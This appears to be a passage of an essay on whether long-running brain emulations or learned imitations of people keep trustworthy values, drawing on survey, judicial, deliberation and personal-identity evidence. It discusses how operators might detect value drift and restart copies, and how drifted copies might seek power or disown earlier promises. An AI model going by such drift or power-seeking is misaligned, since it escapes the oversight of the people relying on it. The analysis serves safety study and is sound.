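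Instincts also change with practice. Medical students who feel faint at their first dissection usually get used to it, and an emulation that spent decades calmly discussing mass killing might become less horrified by it. The operator could get a fresh reaction by starting a new instance from the original snapshot and explaining the older instance's plan to it. This check would let the original self warn against its future self's mistakes, the reverse of Yudkowsky's idea of letting our distant future selves warn us. The check would work well for a plan to kill people, but poorly for a plan the new instance couldn't understand.

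Another participant worried that idealized people in a safe, familiar setting would lack experiences they needed, as Hitchens did before he was waterboarded. Christiano replied that idealized people could choose whatever experiences they thought would best help them reach correct views, without the limits of technology or the pressure of competition. The participant accepted this, and Dai added that idealized people could also wait until they were ready for an experience.

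This answers the complaint about missing experience, but it lets the idealized person choose the order of their experiences. In the example of loyalty and impartiality, the order determined the result. So a person who chooses which experiences to have first, and decides when they are ready for the rest, is partly choosing their final values without knowing what those values will be.

### How much agreement is enough

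MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people would converge on the same moral view, even with excellent AI advisers and no factual mistakes. They argue, in part, that people agree today because health, wealth and freedom are useful for almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty of these, people will have to decide what to use them for. Someone who wants the most intense pleasure and someone who wants people's preferences satisfied would both cure diseases first, but they might then build very different worlds.

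MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that without objective moral facts, ethics has too many "free parameters", questions that reasoning alone doesn't settle. Two people might both accept classical utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total of happiness minus suffering. They would still need to agree on what happiness is, which experiences contain the most of it, and which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently. MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason why people with different intuitions should choose the same answers from such a vast range.

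When it is unclear whether reflection converges, betting that it does makes more sense for people who are unsure what they value than for people with firm convictions. Some might argue that the bet is the safest choice because people who cling to their present views lose something if reflection converges, and every outcome is equally good if it doesn't. One of Carlsmith's readers rejected this argument. People with firm convictions can lose something they care about by following a process that leads somewhere arbitrary. Even people who are unsure what they value could protect the few convictions they are sure of.

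MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether people would agree closely enough to create a future that achieves most of what is possible. Trusting a powerful imitation requires less agreement. Its copies could disagree about art, pleasure and the ideal size of the population, as long as they all refused to seize power or harm people. Carlsmith thinks this kind of partial agreement is plausible, because none of his remotely plausible idealized selves would devote their resources to eating bricks or torturing cats, however much they disagreed about other things.

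But careful reflection could undermine even the refusal to harm people. Taken literally, classical utilitarianism implies that it would be right to replace humanity with other minds if they would turn the same resources into enough extra happiness. Many people who find the theory attractive would still refuse, because they also care about particular people, about consent or about keeping promises. These commitments can look like inconsistencies to someone who judges them by the theory alone. An emulation that spent three centuries removing inconsistencies from its values might therefore abandon the commitments that had made it safe.

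## What happens to people who reflect for a living

Nobody has spent three centuries examining their own values, but philosophers and senior judges spend decades thinking hard about moral and legal questions. If long reflection tends to make people agree more, there should be some sign of it over their careers. The most useful records are a survey that the same philosophers took twice and the votes of US Supreme Court justices.

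### The same philosophers eleven years apart

In 2009 the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed 931 professional philosophers on 30 questions, from the existence of God to the nature of time. They repeated the questions in 2020, and about 337 of the original respondents, a number inferred from the published percentages, answered again. The table shows how this group answered the questions closest to ethics. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone switches it to a side track, where it will kill one.

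| Answer | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Trolley problem: switch | 74.8% | 67.4% |
| Trolley problem: don't switch | 6.2% | 10.7% |
| Consequentialism (only outcomes matter) | 29.4% | 23.7% |
| Deontology (some acts are wrong whatever their outcomes) | 22.8% | 20.8% |
| Virtue ethics (good character comes first) | 16.0% | 18.7% |
| Moral realism (there are moral facts) | 54.9% | 56.4% |
| Moral anti-realism | 30.6% | 27.6% |

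The 2020 survey made it easier to endorse a mixture of views, which drew people away from the main answers. PhilPeople, which hosts the results, therefore also reports "swing", the change in an answer's share minus the average change across all the answers to that question. "Switch" lost 7.4 points and "don't switch" gained 4.5, an average change of -1.45 points, so the swing towards not switching was 5.9 points. That was the largest swing on any question in this group, and most were under 2 points.

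Bourget and Chalmers thought this tended to confirm the common impression that philosophers rarely change their minds. The figures can't quite show that, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. At least 7.7% of the group must have changed their answer about moral theories, but the totals could be the same even if everyone had. The totals also don't show that the group really moved. If a fifth of its members had switched into or out of an answer at random, that answer's share would typically have shifted by about 2.4 points, and most of the recorded shifts are about that size or smaller.

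Philosophers showed no sign of growing agreement between 2009 and 2020. On 29 questions with comparable figures, the most popular answer in 2009 lost ground to its nearest rival on 17, gained on 10 and stayed level on two. Support for the three moral theories was more evenly split in 2020 than in 2009. The data are noisy, so this is only weak evidence that philosophers are moving apart, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that another decade of argument brings them noticeably closer.

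A defender of convergence could fairly object that philosophers' published views are a bad test, because philosophers build careers on defending positions and journals have little use for a paper that agrees with everyone else. But the survey was anonymous by default, so respondents risked nothing by answering differently. The eleven years between the two surveys are also only about 2% of the time a 500-year-old emulation would have had. Two surveys can't show whether the swing on the trolley problem was part of a long trend or a temporary fluctuation.

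A profession's views can also change because new people join it, even if its existing members change little. Some of the changes in philosophy since 2009 came about this way. In the 2020 survey, younger philosophers were more likely to be vegans on principle, which was the strongest correlation between any view and year of birth (0.27). No younger colleagues would replace a single emulation thinking alone, so the history of philosophy may overstate how much one mind would change.

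### Expert judgments still depend on order

The order of the arguments decided the outcome in the invented example of loyalty and impartiality, and order affects real experts too. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, gave professional philosophers and other academics versions of the trolley problem in different orders. They also used a disease-outbreak puzzle in which the same choice can be described by how many people will be saved or how many will die.

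The order and the wording changed philosophers' answers as much as the other academics'. Some participants had to wait before answering and were encouraged to think about other versions of the case and other ways to describe it, but this didn't reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among people who claimed expertise on the specific issues or had held a stable opinion about them before the experiment.

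In an earlier experiment, published in 2012, the same two researchers found that the order of the cases also influenced which general principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. This is more worrying for long reflection than a changed judgment about one case. Someone seeking reflective equilibrium could adopt a principle to fit a judgment that was influenced by order, then use that principle to judge other cases.

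Bourget and Chalmers found the same effect in 2020 with a much larger group. Their survey included the footbridge case, in which the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Among philosophers who said not to push him, 83.6% would switch the trolley to the side track if they answered that question first, but only 67.1% would if they answered the footbridge question first. Some of them apparently wanted to be consistent after refusing to kill one person to save five. Order made almost no difference among those who would push the man.

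But this pair of questions seems unusual. Bourget and Chalmers tested nine other pairs on related topics and found no order effect that survived correction for the number of tests. All these experiments also took place in one sitting, so they show that expertise doesn't remove the influence of order, but not that the influence lasts for years. A philosopher who meets both cases many times may forget which came first.

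Few studies follow the same people over several years. In one that did, 226 students of philosophy or cognitive science at the University of Warsaw judged ten famous thought experiments up to seven times over about three and a half years. Each rating, from −5 to 5, combined a student's answer with their confidence in it. After one semester, the philosophy students were much less willing to say that a person whose belief is true only by luck knows it. Most of that shift came at once and lasted, probably because their course had taught them the standard view.

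The pattern was different for their moral judgments. One case asks whether you have a duty to stay connected to a sick violinist who needs the use of your body to survive. The philosophy students moved about one point towards such a duty during their second year, when their ethics classes discussed the case, and moved back about as far the next semester. Their answers about whether to plug into a machine that supplies pleasant experiences didn't change measurably. So a few years of philosophical training can move people towards a textbook answer where there is one, but it moved them less, or only briefly, on these questions about how to live.

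### Supreme Court justices

Justices of the US Supreme Court serve for life, hear argument on both sides of every case, and usually have to explain their decisions in writing. Epstein, Martin and colleagues (2007), in *Ideological Drift Among Supreme Court Justices*, found that 22 of the 26 justices who had served at least ten annual terms since 1937 drifted ideologically. Twelve moved to the left, seven moved to the right and three moved in both directions. The other four stayed roughly where they were. Many commentators nonetheless assume that justices' outlook is fixed by the time they are appointed.

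Counting liberal and conservative votes alone can't show that a justice's views have changed, because the cases change too. Suppose a justice thinks that police need a warrant to search a home. The justice will usually side with defendants in a year when most cases involve searches without a warrant, and with the police the next year if most involve searches with one. The voting record will then move sharply to the right without any change in the justice's views.

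Epstein and colleagues dealt with this problem using a statistical model that two of them, Andrew Martin and Kevin Quinn, had developed. The model uses who votes with whom to estimate each justice's position on a left–right scale and the point on that scale where each case divides the court. It compares justices who never sat together through others whose service overlapped. However, a court moving left and cases moving right can produce the same votes. When the votes would fit every justice moving equally in the same direction, the model assumes that the cases changed instead.

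The scores therefore show only how justices moved relative to one another. If every justice became more troubled by executions at the same rate, the scores would not show it. An operator who checked a group of emulations only against each other would likewise miss any drift they all shared.

Epstein and colleagues tested how well newspaper editorials from before each justice's confirmation predicted the justice's later position. The predictions were fairly good for the first term, but by the tenth the typical error was 37.3% larger. Justices whom editors had expected to be conservative were still more conservative on average, but individual justices had scattered further from the predictions. That looks more like wandering than convergence, although we can't tell from two points in time whether the scatter would keep growing or level off.

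The timing varied widely. Earl Warren moved left within about two terms and then held steady. Sandra Day O'Connor stayed close to her first-year position until about her tenth term, then moved slowly left for the rest of her career, so a justice who had been stable for a decade could still drift. Drift in the scores did not always matter in practice, though. Antonin Scalia started so far to the right that moving further would have changed few of his votes.

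Harry Blackmun is the best-known example of drift. In 1972 he dissented when the Supreme Court struck down the existing death penalty laws, writing that he personally abhorred the death penalty but thought that abolishing it was a job for legislators. In 1994 he announced that he would no longer support it in any case, because he had concluded that courts could not apply it fairly. He once told a reporter that he was no more liberal than before and that the court had moved around him. Much of his change on the death penalty concerned evidence and the proper role of a judge, and may not count as value drift, which shows how hard it is to infer values from votes.

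The justices' shifts need not come from reflection. Epstein and colleagues mention several other possible causes, including public opinion, the president's politics, influence from fellow justices and a wish for good press. Warren Burger's most liberal terms coincided with the only Democratic presidency of his time on the court. An isolated emulation would escape most of these pressures, which might make its values steadier, but it would also lose any social pull towards average views.

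### A weekend of argument and three months of silence

Ordinary people can change their opinions quickly when they have time and material to think. In September 2019, America in One Room brought more than 500 registered voters from across the United States to Texas for a long weekend of deliberative polling. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample of people answer a survey, read balanced briefings, discuss them in small groups, question experts, and then answer the survey again. A comparison group answered the same questions without attending. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), James Fishkin and colleagues reported that the Republicans and Democrats who attended moved substantially closer on many of the policies that had divided them most, and came to dislike each other less.

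This is the clearest case of convergence among the groups considered here, but the convergence is on policy, and better information can produce that without changing anyone's values. The organizers also chose the briefings and trained the moderators, and people may soften their views when they sit next to someone who would be hurt by them.

Some of the effects lasted after people went home. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), also by Fishkin and colleagues, found that participants' votes still differed from the comparison group's about a year later. The paper attributes this mainly to increased political engagement, so it is better evidence that people kept paying attention than that they kept each new opinion. A one-year follow-up after a single weekend also can't show what would happen after decades of weekly deliberation.

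Long meditation retreats come closer to the isolation of a fast emulation, since people spend months examining their own minds and have little contact with the outside world. The most thorough study, the Shamatha Project, assigned 60 experienced meditators to attend a three-month retreat in Colorado either immediately or later. Those who went first reported a greater sense of purpose, and they showed more sadness and less contempt or disgust when they watched films of people suffering. These results suggest a change in how much they cared about others, but the researchers measured emotional reactions, not how people ranked their values.

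Seven years later, the project's researchers tested 40 of the participants again and found that some of their gains in attention had lasted. The follow-up did not establish whether their values had changed or whether they had become more alike. The participants had chosen to spend three months meditating, and most kept up the practice afterwards, so even a lasting change in values would be hard to attribute to the retreat alone.

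### Whether more time brings more movement

Time alone doesn't predict how much these people's views changed. The voters shifted more in a weekend than the philosophers, as a group, did in eleven years, and the Warsaw students made their largest change in one semester. Both the voters and the students met information or arguments that were new to them. Professional philosophers had heard most of the standard arguments long before 2009, so those arguments may already have had most of their effect.

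If that is right, the values of an emulation that kept going over familiar arguments might settle within a few decades. If it kept discovering new arguments, or facing questions that no human had faced, its values might keep changing for centuries. The justices give some support to the second possibility, since their work constantly brings new disputes and most of the justices drifted. But they also worked under political pressures that the philosophers mostly escaped, so comparing the two groups can't isolate the effect of new questions.

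Agreement seems to depend on what people start with in common and how they deliberate. The voters' views moved closer together after they read the same briefings and talked to each other under rules meant to keep the discussion fair. The philosophers share a large literature and argue constantly, yet they remain divided over basic moral theory. One possible reason is that facts can settle many disputes about policy but few about what matters in itself, which would follow from MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument about free parameters. An emulation asked to settle its final values would be doing work more like the philosophers' than the voters'.

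Self-selection makes all of this harder to interpret. In the 2020 survey, 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion who chose between theism and atheism were theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers. It seems likelier that believers are drawn to the subject than that studying the arguments leads people to believe in God. Similarly, people who become philosophers or judges may be unusually attached to their opinions, or unusually good at defending them. An emulation of such a person would probably inherit those traits, and so might reflect quite differently from an emulation of someone else.

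An emulation could also reflect for far longer than any human has. A philosopher who spends 1,000 hours a year on moral questions for 40 years accumulates 40,000 hours. An emulation that spent 3,000 subjective hours a year on them for 500 years would accumulate 1.5 million, nearly 40 times as many. Human careers might cover only the early stage of such a process, when a person's initial views still dominate.

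All of these careers also involved other people. Philosophers send their work to reviewers who look for mistakes, and justices need their colleagues' votes to win a case. These reviewers and colleagues have different histories and don't all make the same mistakes. A community of copies could talk among themselves but would lack that variety.

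## Whether a long-running imitation remains the person who was copied

Harry Blackmun's view of the death penalty changed greatly between 1972 and 1994, but nobody doubted that he was still the man the Senate had confirmed. It would be reasonable to doubt that a 500-year-old emulation was still the person who was copied. People would give an emulation important work largely because its original agreed to the job, made promises about it and had behaved well for decades. If the emulation is no longer that person, it is unclear how much people can still rely on the agreement, the promises and the good record.

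### Fading links and an unbroken chain

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguishes two relations that normally go together. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links between a person at two times, and it comes in degrees. Parfit calls it strong when there are at least half as many direct links as nearly everyone has from one day to the next. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. Parfit was strongly connected to himself the day before, and that self to the one a day earlier, so he was psychologically continuous with himself twenty years before, though not strongly connected to that self.

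Suppose an emulation keeps 90% of its remaining direct links to its starting point each decade. After *t* years the share left is

0.9^(*t*/10),

which is 35% after a century and 0.5% after five. The share falls below half after about 66 years. But the emulation loses only about 0.003% of these links from one day to the next, so each day is strongly connected to the day before and the chain never breaks.

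The 90% figure may be too high. If half the links are lost every twenty years, roughly the rate implied by Parfit's remark about himself, only about 3% remain after a century. A constant rate is also a simplification, since people will keep their native language longer than their memory of a particular day.

The psychological links that last longest may have little to do with who someone is. Parfit imagines people who reproduce by splitting in two, starting with Eve. Her distant descendant Quinquagesima inherits knowledge of many facts and the ability to speak and swim, but nothing that distinguished Eve from everyone else. A very old emulation could likewise remain plainly human but no longer be recognizable as the person who was copied.

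Parfit thought that connectedness and continuity both matter. In *Personal Identity* (1971), he had suggested that connectedness matters more, but by 1984 he knew of no good argument for ranking them. He argued, though, that continuity alone isn't enough. If two days from now you will remember only what happens to you tomorrow, the chain of memory will be intact, but you will have lost every memory of your life so far, and most people would deeply regret that.

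Parfit thought that being destroyed and replaced by an exact replica would be about as good as ordinary survival, because the replica would have all the same psychological links to the earlier person. People who think a person must keep the same brain would say that an emulation was never the original, but even they could expect a perfect copy to behave like the original on its first day.

A learned imitator starts with weaker links to the person it copies. Parfit describes a climber who is knocked unconscious in a fall and later learns from a companion what the companion shouted just before it. Years later, the climber seems to remember the shout. The apparent memory is accurate, but it comes from the companion's report rather than from hearing the shout. An imitator's "memories" of the original person's childhood would be like this at best.

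### Methuselah

In "Survival and Identity" (1976), the philosopher David Lewis discussed Methuselah, who lives for 969 years in the Bible. In Lewis's version, new memories crowd out old ones, so that at 150 Methuselah remembers hardly anything from before he was 20. By 220 he has lost almost all the opinions and character he had at 90. He learns not to set himself goals too far ahead, because he will have stopped caring about them by then.

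Lewis thought of a person as a series of brief stages, each lasting a moment or so. In *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, Lewis (1983) compares a person to a train, which includes all the cars that are coupled together. But he requires every stage of a person to be mentally related to every other stage, whereas each car in a train need only connect to the next one. If each stage needed only to be related to the next, Methuselah would be one person for all 969 years of his life.

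For simplicity, he supposes that this relation holds only between stages at most 137 years apart. Every 137-year stretch of Methuselah's life is then a person. When Methuselah is 400, one person who began at 263 is about to end, another who will last until 537 is just beginning, and infinitely many others are partway through. They all share the present stage, so anyone counting the people in the room would still count one.

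On this account, no person who existed when an emulation was copied would still exist 138 subjective years later, even though no one would have died in the ordinary sense. The cut-off is arbitrary because the links fade gradually. *Is Connectedness Necessary to What Matters in Survival?* (2001) contrasts Lewis's view with the standard psychological theory, which doesn't require connectedness and so allows one person to last the whole 969 years.

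In a lecture republished by Brewminate, the philosopher Shelly Kagan imagines being Methuselah and becoming vicious and self-absorbed by the age of 500, with no dramatic change at any point. Under the standard theory, an evolving personality is enough for identity, so the cruel old man is still Kagan. That would hardly comfort someone who wanted to live that long, or someone who had trusted the young Kagan with power.

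In his reply to Lewis, Parfit called the case of Methuselah more important than the case of one person dividing into two. A long-running emulation would be an example of both, since copying would divide it from its original and it would then live long enough to resemble Methuselah.

Parfit imagines a race of people with everlasting bodies, whose direct psychological links last about 500 years. When one of them says "I spent a period exploring the Himalayas", listeners can't assume that the speaker remembers the trip, had a similar character then, or still has any of the same plans. Parfit suggests that such people use "I" only for the part of their lives to which they are most strongly connected, and call the rest earlier or later selves. Listeners would be equally unsure what to expect from an old emulation that said "I promised never to do that".

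### Boredom or change

Bernard Williams thought an endless life would go wrong whether or not the person changed. His essay "The Makropulos Case" (1973) discusses Elina Makropulos, a character in Karel Čapek's play of the same name, who has drunk an elixir that has kept her at 42 for three hundred years. Everything that could happen to a woman of her character has already happened to her. She has become bored and cold, and she refuses another dose and dies.

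Williams argued that people want to go on living because of what he called categorical desires, such as the wish to finish a book or see a child grow up. These give them a reason to be alive, whereas the desire for lunch matters only if they are going to be alive anyway. An endless life is worth choosing only if I am clearly the one living it and my future fits the aims that make me want to survive now. If my character stays the same, my categorical desires eventually run out. If it keeps changing, new desires replace them, but my future no longer fits the aims I have now.

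John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that some pleasures don't run out. *Against Professional Philosophy* (2020) summarizes his reply as saying that people can enjoy such pleasures forever if they space them out properly instead of repeating them obsessively. In *Immortality and Boredom*, Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014) distinguish several kinds of boredom and immortality, and deny that boredom is inevitable under various combinations of them. Gorman defends a weaker version of Williams's claim, that a few people with unusual psychological features might enjoy living forever, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them.

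Boredom also doesn't make a life pointless. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) describes someone who finds life utterly tedious but runs a very effective malaria-eradication programme, and so has excellent reasons to stay alive. A bored emulation could also go on doing valuable work. Its operator should still worry about the coldness in Williams's example, because an emulation might keep the original person's principles but gradually stop caring enough to act on them.

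The usual reply about change is that ordinary lives contain it too. As 1000-Word Philosophy points out, toddlers have good reason to live into adulthood, although as adults they will care about things that no toddler would consider pursuing. This is a strong reply to Williams, who was asking whether a very long life would be good for the person living it, but it gives others much less reason to trust the person who results. People wait to see what an adult is like before putting them in charge of a hospital, however kind they were as a toddler.

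### Which changes make someone seem like a different person

Parfit's links range from remembering breakfast to opposing torture, and a simple count gives them all equal weight, which most people don't. The psychologist Nina Strohminger and the philosopher Shaun Nichols reported five experiments in "The Essential Moral Self" (2014), in which participants judged how much various mental changes, caused by a brain transplant in one experiment and a pill in another, would affect who someone was. Moral traits mattered most. Memory, particularly of emotional and personal events, also mattered a good deal, while perception and basic mental skills mattered about as little as physical features.

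Invented cases may not show how people react to someone they know. Strohminger and Nichols ("Neurodegeneration and Identity", 2015) therefore surveyed 248 relatives of patients with Alzheimer's disease, which mainly affects memory at first; frontotemporal dementia, which often changes how people treat others; or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement. Relatives of patients with frontotemporal dementia were the most likely to feel that the patient had become someone else, and relatives of patients with ALS were the least likely. Moral change was the main predictor of this feeling, and memory loss had no measurable effect.

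If these results carry over to emulations, an old emulation whose conscience had changed would not seem like its original, even if its memories were perfectly preserved. The evidence is limited because the relatives were judging people they cared for every day, and it must be hard to rate a husband's morals without thinking about how he now treats you.

The psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom raised a more basic objection in "Nothing Personal" (2018). When people say that someone is "not the same person", they may just mean that he is very different. A woman might say this of her husband without doubting that she is still married to him. Parfit drew the same distinction, noting that if we say "he" is no longer the same person after an accident, we are still talking about one man. The experiments are therefore better evidence about which changes damage relationships than about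 when someone ceases to exist. The results are still useful because trust depends on relationships.

The direction of change also affects these judgments. Kevin Tobia, in "Personal Identity and the Phineas Gage Effect" (2015), gave people a story about a man whose character changed after an injury. Readers were more inclined to think he had become a different person if he went from kind to cruel than from cruel to kind. Operators who rely on a feeling of familiarity to detect drift could therefore miss large changes in an emulation if its new values pleased them.

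How connected people feel to their own future also affects their choices. In "On Intertemporal Selfishness" (2011), Daniel Bartels and Oleg Urminsky had graduating students read that graduation would change their identity either a lot or very little. Those who expected a big change were more willing to take a smaller reward soon instead of a larger one later. They seem to have cared less about benefits to a future self they expected to have less in common with.

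An emulation that expected to be a different person in two centuries might similarly care little about rewards or punishments due then. Parfit raises the same issue about criminals, since the threat of a distant punishment deters only people who care about their later selves. Weak concern for the future might also make an emulation less interested in gathering power for later use, but it need not make the emulation selfish in the present. In the 2013 study "Selfless Giving", Bartels, Trevor Kvaran and Nichols found that people who expected greater change in themselves gave more to others.

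### Consent

Suppose a forty-year-old agrees to be copied and to have the copy work for 500 subjective years. Whether the copy has consented depends partly on whose decision this was. Lewis argues that when one person is about to become two, any thought that occurs before the division belongs to both of them. On this view, the copy's consent is as real as the original's, even though only the copy has to do the work.

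Earlier consent becomes a weaker justification as the emulation ages. On Lewis's account of Methuselah, nobody who took part in the decision still exists once the psychological links to that time have faded. Parfit reaches a similar conclusion differently, arguing that we should not do to our future selves what it would be wrong to do to other people, and that others may sometimes step in to prevent it. Committing a distant later self to centuries of labour begins to look like signing a contract for someone else.

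If continuity were all that mattered, the original agreement would cover all 500 years. Even then, asking the emulation again would be better than relying on that agreement, because nobody at forty knows what the third century of such a life is like. The emulation's new answer may reflect values that the original person would have hated, but the older emulation is the one that has to go on working, and it seems wrong to keep it working against its will because an earlier self, now long gone, agreed to it.

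### Promises

Parfit (1973), in *Later Selves and Moral Principles*, notes that if someone promises to help you and all your later selves, changes in your character don't weaken the promise. But if you say "I, and all my later selves, shall help you", someone could plausibly reply that you can bind only your present self. An operator could therefore make a lasting promise to an emulation more easily than the emulation could make one in return.

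Parfit's view allows the emulation's later selves to inherit its promises. If it makes sense to think that children take on their parents' commitments, it makes sense to think the same of later selves. One could add that an emulation which keeps its original's job, reputation and access to resources has accepted the benefits of the old agreement and should accept its duties too. That is a reason why it ought to keep the promise, but an operator also needs to know whether it will, which depends on whether it still intends to.

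Parfit's best-known example concerns a promise to a person who later changes. A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century will inherit large estates, and he means to give the land to the peasants. Because he fears his ideals will fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to give that consent and, if he ever asks for it, to regard him as a corrupted later self. When he does ask in middle age, she may feel that she can't agree without betraying the young man she married.

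An emulation might similarly ask its operator at the start to ignore any future wish for more power. Normally, the person who receives a promise can release the person who made it. If Parfit's example is persuasive, the emulation could not release the operator after 300 years, because the self that received the promise would no longer exist. But the same reasoning would also protect the young self's mistakes. If the Russian had been a young reactionary who made his wife promise never to free the family's serfs, few people would want her to keep that promise after he changed his mind.

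### A good record

A record of good behaviour is evidence about someone's character, so its value depends on how much of that character remains. Parfit makes a similar point about punishment. He imagines a ninety-year-old Nobel Peace Prize winner who confesses to injuring a policeman in a drunken brawl at twenty, and suggests that the old man may no longer deserve to be punished. By the same reasoning, an old emulation might deserve little credit for the original person's kindness. Parfit adds that whether to detain someone to prevent future crimes depends on what the person is like now, and the same must be true of whether to give someone power.

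A rough calculation shows how the evidence weakens. Suppose one person in a hundred would be dangerous with great power, and a volunteer's excellent record lowers the risk to one in a thousand. Suppose also that the chance the emulation still has its original's relevant values equals the share of links remaining in the earlier example, and that if it has lost them, its values are those of a random person. The risk is then about 0.7% after a century and almost 1% after five centuries. By then the record provides almost no evidence about the emulation, even though the chain is still unbroken.

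This overstates the loss if moral traits last longer than most memories, and understates the risk if isolation produces values worse than a random person's. An operator could also learn much more from two hundred years of the emulation's good conduct than from the original's forty, provided the emulation had faced real temptations during that time.

### A stranger with good values

If an emulation's values remain good, it matters little for safety whether it is still the person who was copied. An emulation that had forgotten the original person's whole life but still refused to harm people would be safer than one that remembered everything and had become cruel.

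Identity matters more to the volunteer, who may have agreed to be copied in the hope of living on. Parfit thinks how much you value a future self depends on both how connected you are to it and whether you think its features are good. He imagines losing his untidiness, his laziness, his fear of flying, his nicotine addiction and all his memories of a wretched life, and considers this an improvement despite the lost connections. A volunteer might likewise welcome an emulation that had grown wiser and forgotten a miserable childhood, but take no comfort in an admirable one that had forgotten the volunteer's children.

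Identity would also affect what the emulation may do in its original's name, such as spending the original's savings or speaking for the original's family. Parfit believed that his view of personal identity should change many moral judgments of this kind. *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters* (Steuwer, 2020) disputes that it has such consequences for moral theory. If Steuwer is right, a court could accept that almost nothing connects a 500-year-old emulation to its original and still hold it responsible for the original's debts. But it would be much harder to justify giving the emulation control of a power grid on the grounds that its original had been a good neighbour.

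## Keeping one era's values or changing with society

An emulation that kept all the values of the person it was copied from might not have good ones, because people take many of their values from their time and place. Some of what respectable people believed two centuries ago now seems monstrous. Anyone who runs an emulation for a long time therefore has to decide whether its values should change as society's do.

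### How other people hold values in place

Most people want their friends and colleagues to think well of them, so they drop many cruel or eccentric ideas before acting on them. When someone does act on one, others argue with them, avoid them or call the police. People also learn what to admire from examples that everyone around them knows, such as saints, war heroes and characters in films.

Learning from examples introduces errors, because the learner has to guess what made each example admirable. In the Overcoming Bias blog post *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, Robin Hanson argues that these errors may cancel out when many people learn independently from varied examples. But culture often spreads through a few famous films, songs and historical events, and if everyone draws the same wrong lesson from the same film, their errors don't cancel out.

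Correction by other people also takes time. For a mind running at a thousand times human speed, a friend's objection that comes a day later arrives after 2.7 subjective years, and a committee's reply that takes a month arrives after 83.

The effect on drift could be large. Suppose other people pull a person's values back towards the average by 2% of the distance each year. An emulation running a thousand times faster would live through 500 years in six months, but in that time the pull would remove only about 1% of the distance. Its values would drift almost as far as in a random walk with no pull.

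That calculation assumes that the pull comes only from other people. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, thinks human biology creates at least very strong biases towards certain values. An emulation would keep any of these biases that lie in the brain's wiring. A participant in the same online discussion quoted Hanson, who sees no obvious limits to the values human culture can produce and expects emulations to inherit this flexibility.

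### A merchant copied in 1800

Suppose an operator in London had copied the mind of an ordinary merchant in 1800. The merchant was kind to his family and honest in business. He thought slavery was regrettable but necessary for the sugar trade, and took it for granted that a wife's property belonged to her husband. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and began to end slavery in most of the empire in 1834. British women did not win the vote in parliamentary elections until 1918, and even then only some of them did.

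The operator could manage the copy's values in four ways.

| Design | Source of new values | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the merchant's values | None, though he can learn new facts | He keeps the moral mistakes of 1800 |
| Let him follow living society | Current books, news and conversation | He adopts society's new mistakes |
| Replace him with newly copied people | People who grew up later | Whoever picks the people picks the values |
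| Run a fast society of imitations | The members' own arguments and customs | The members confirm each other's mistakes |

### Freezing the merchant's values

To freeze the merchant's values, the operator would test him regularly and undo any change, for instance by restarting him from his snapshot. Learning new facts could still correct some of his mistakes. If he tolerates slavery partly because he thinks Africans can't govern themselves, evidence to the contrary might change his mind without changing his deeper values. But if he knows what slaves suffer and simply cares more about property, new facts might not change his mind. If his values then changed anyway, the operator would treat the change as a fault and undo it.

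The operator would also have to decide which changes came from learning and which were drift. An operator in 1800 would probably have shared many of the merchant's prejudices, so might have mistaken moral insight for drift.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill uses the term *value lock-in* for an event that makes a single set of values persist for an extremely long time. He argues that advanced AI could cause it, because software can be copied exactly and has no fixed lifespan, so a ruling group could hand power to systems that would keep the group's values indefinitely. Nearly every past generation held some values that we now find abhorrent, and it would be surprising if ours were the first to get everything right. MacAskill also argues that the abolition of slavery was not inevitable and owed a great deal to a small number of campaigners. If he is right, economic progress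 might not have ended slavery in a world that had locked in the values of 1800.

A single frozen merchant who only gave advice would not lock in his era's values, since people could ignore him as they ignore old books. The danger would come from giving him power, or from filling thousands of jobs with copies of him who never retired to make way for younger people.

The result also depends heavily on whom the operator copies. In the 1790s many British families refused to buy sugar grown by slaves, and Mary Wollstonecraft published *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman*. A frozen copy of Wollstonecraft would seem much better to us than a frozen copy of a merchant, but most operators in 1800 would have thought the merchant safer.

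One advantage of freezing a copy's values is that other people can find out what they are and plan around them, which is harder with a mind that keeps changing.

### Following living society

An emulation could follow society by reading and talking to people, and a learned imitator could do so by training on new text every year. This is difficult for a mind that runs much faster than a human's. At a thousand times human speed, the merchant would live through 7,000 subjective years before Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. To him, society's opinions would hardly ever change, so following them would be almost the same as keeping his own values fixed.

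If he ran at ordinary speed, he would probably have turned against slavery by 1850. By 1910 he might also have come to support eugenics, the movement to improve the population by controlling who had children. Many educated people in Britain supported it at the time.

Hanson thinks society's values are now especially likely to go wrong. According to *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, he believes that competition between species produces more adaptation than evolution within each species, and that the same is true of cultures. But few separate cultures remain to compete. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson writes that hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones and then to a single elite world culture. Because people are now rich, healthy and mostly at peace, cultures rarely die. Harmful norms therefore disappear mainly through differences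 in birth rates, which take centuries to have much effect. Activists we regard as heroes also keep pushing for cultural changes that have little to do with whether a culture can survive.

Hanson doesn't expect the problem to correct itself. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that even if fast-growing groups took over the world, as Christians took over the Roman Empire, they would create new rich and peaceful monocultures that drifted in the same way.

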